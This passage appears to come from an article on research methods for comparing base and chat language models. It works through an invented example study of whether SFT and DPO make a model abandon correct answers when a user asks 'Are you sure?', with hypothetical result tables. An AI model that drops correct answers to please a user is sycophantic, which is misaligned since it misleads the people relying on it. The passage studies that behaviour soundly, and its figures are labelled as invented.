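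Of the models described here, TypewriterLM comes closest to a chat model trained without chatbot responses at any stage, though it has had no preference training. Its base model is weak, answering 43.3 per cent of an easy set of science questions correctly, compared with 55.8 per cent for the talkie base and 77.4 per cent for Qwen3 4B's base. Guessing would give about 25 per cent. If TypewriterLM gave up its answers under pressure, a lack of knowledge would therefore explain this as well as deference would.

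Levine and colleagues report no tests of calibration, variety, sycophancy or refusal, and no such tests on talkie seem to have been published elsewhere. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers' list of checkpoints, includes the historical base, its instruction-tuned version and the modern base, but not the instruction-tuned modern base needed for a full experiment. Applying the same post-training to the modern base would supply all four terms of the bias formula, with "modern text" in place of "assistant data".

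### What a base-versus-chat study should report

Most researchers will keep comparing released checkpoints because the checkpoints are free. Such a study can still be informative if readers can see what differs between the models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether preference training makes an 8-billion-parameter model give up right answers when the user asks "Are you sure?" The table lists the minimum she should report, with invented entries.

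| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Base, then SFT, then DPO. The developer confirms that each checkpoint came from the one before. |
| Text behind the base | Newest text from June 2025. Mid-training included 2 billion tokens of instructions. Amount of chatbot text from the web unknown. |
| Prompts | The same plain-text dialogue for every checkpoint. SFT and DPO checkpoints also tested with the chat template. |
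| Generation | Temperature of 1 and no written reasoning for any checkpoint. |
| Questions | 500 questions that every checkpoint first answered correctly. |
| Scoring | A changed answer counts as giving up. Unreadable replies stay in the total and have their own column. |

The developer also published a checkpoint from before mid-training, so she includes it. Her results, also invented, are percentages of the 500 questions:

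| Checkpoint | Gave up, plain prompt | Unreadable, plain prompt | Gave up, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 6 | 25 | Not tested |
| Base | 18 | 10 | Not tested |
| SFT | 32 | 1 | 38 |
| DPO | 34 | 1 | 41 |

If she had followed common practice, she would have compared the base model on a plain prompt with the final model in its template, found a difference of 23 points and credited it to RLHF. With the same prompt for both, the difference is 16 points, of which SFT accounts for 14 and DPO for 2. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about 6 points if she treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, so she can't claim from a 2-point difference that preference training had any effect. Leaving out the unreadable replies would raise the base model's rate to 20 per cent and reduce the total difference to about 14 points, so her main result doesn't depend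 on that choice.

The 12-point rise before the released base model is harder to interpret because mid-training introduced instructions and other selected text at the same time as it lowered the learning rate. She can say that the behaviour grew during mid-training, but not that the instructions caused it.

With a modest fine-tuning budget, she could add one more model by running the developer's SFT and DPO on the checkpoint from before mid-training. Suppose this model gives up 33 per cent of its answers on the plain prompt. The chat gap is then 1 point and the base gap is 12, so the bias is −11. Post-training raised the rate by 27 points from the earlier checkpoint, but by only 16 from the released base.
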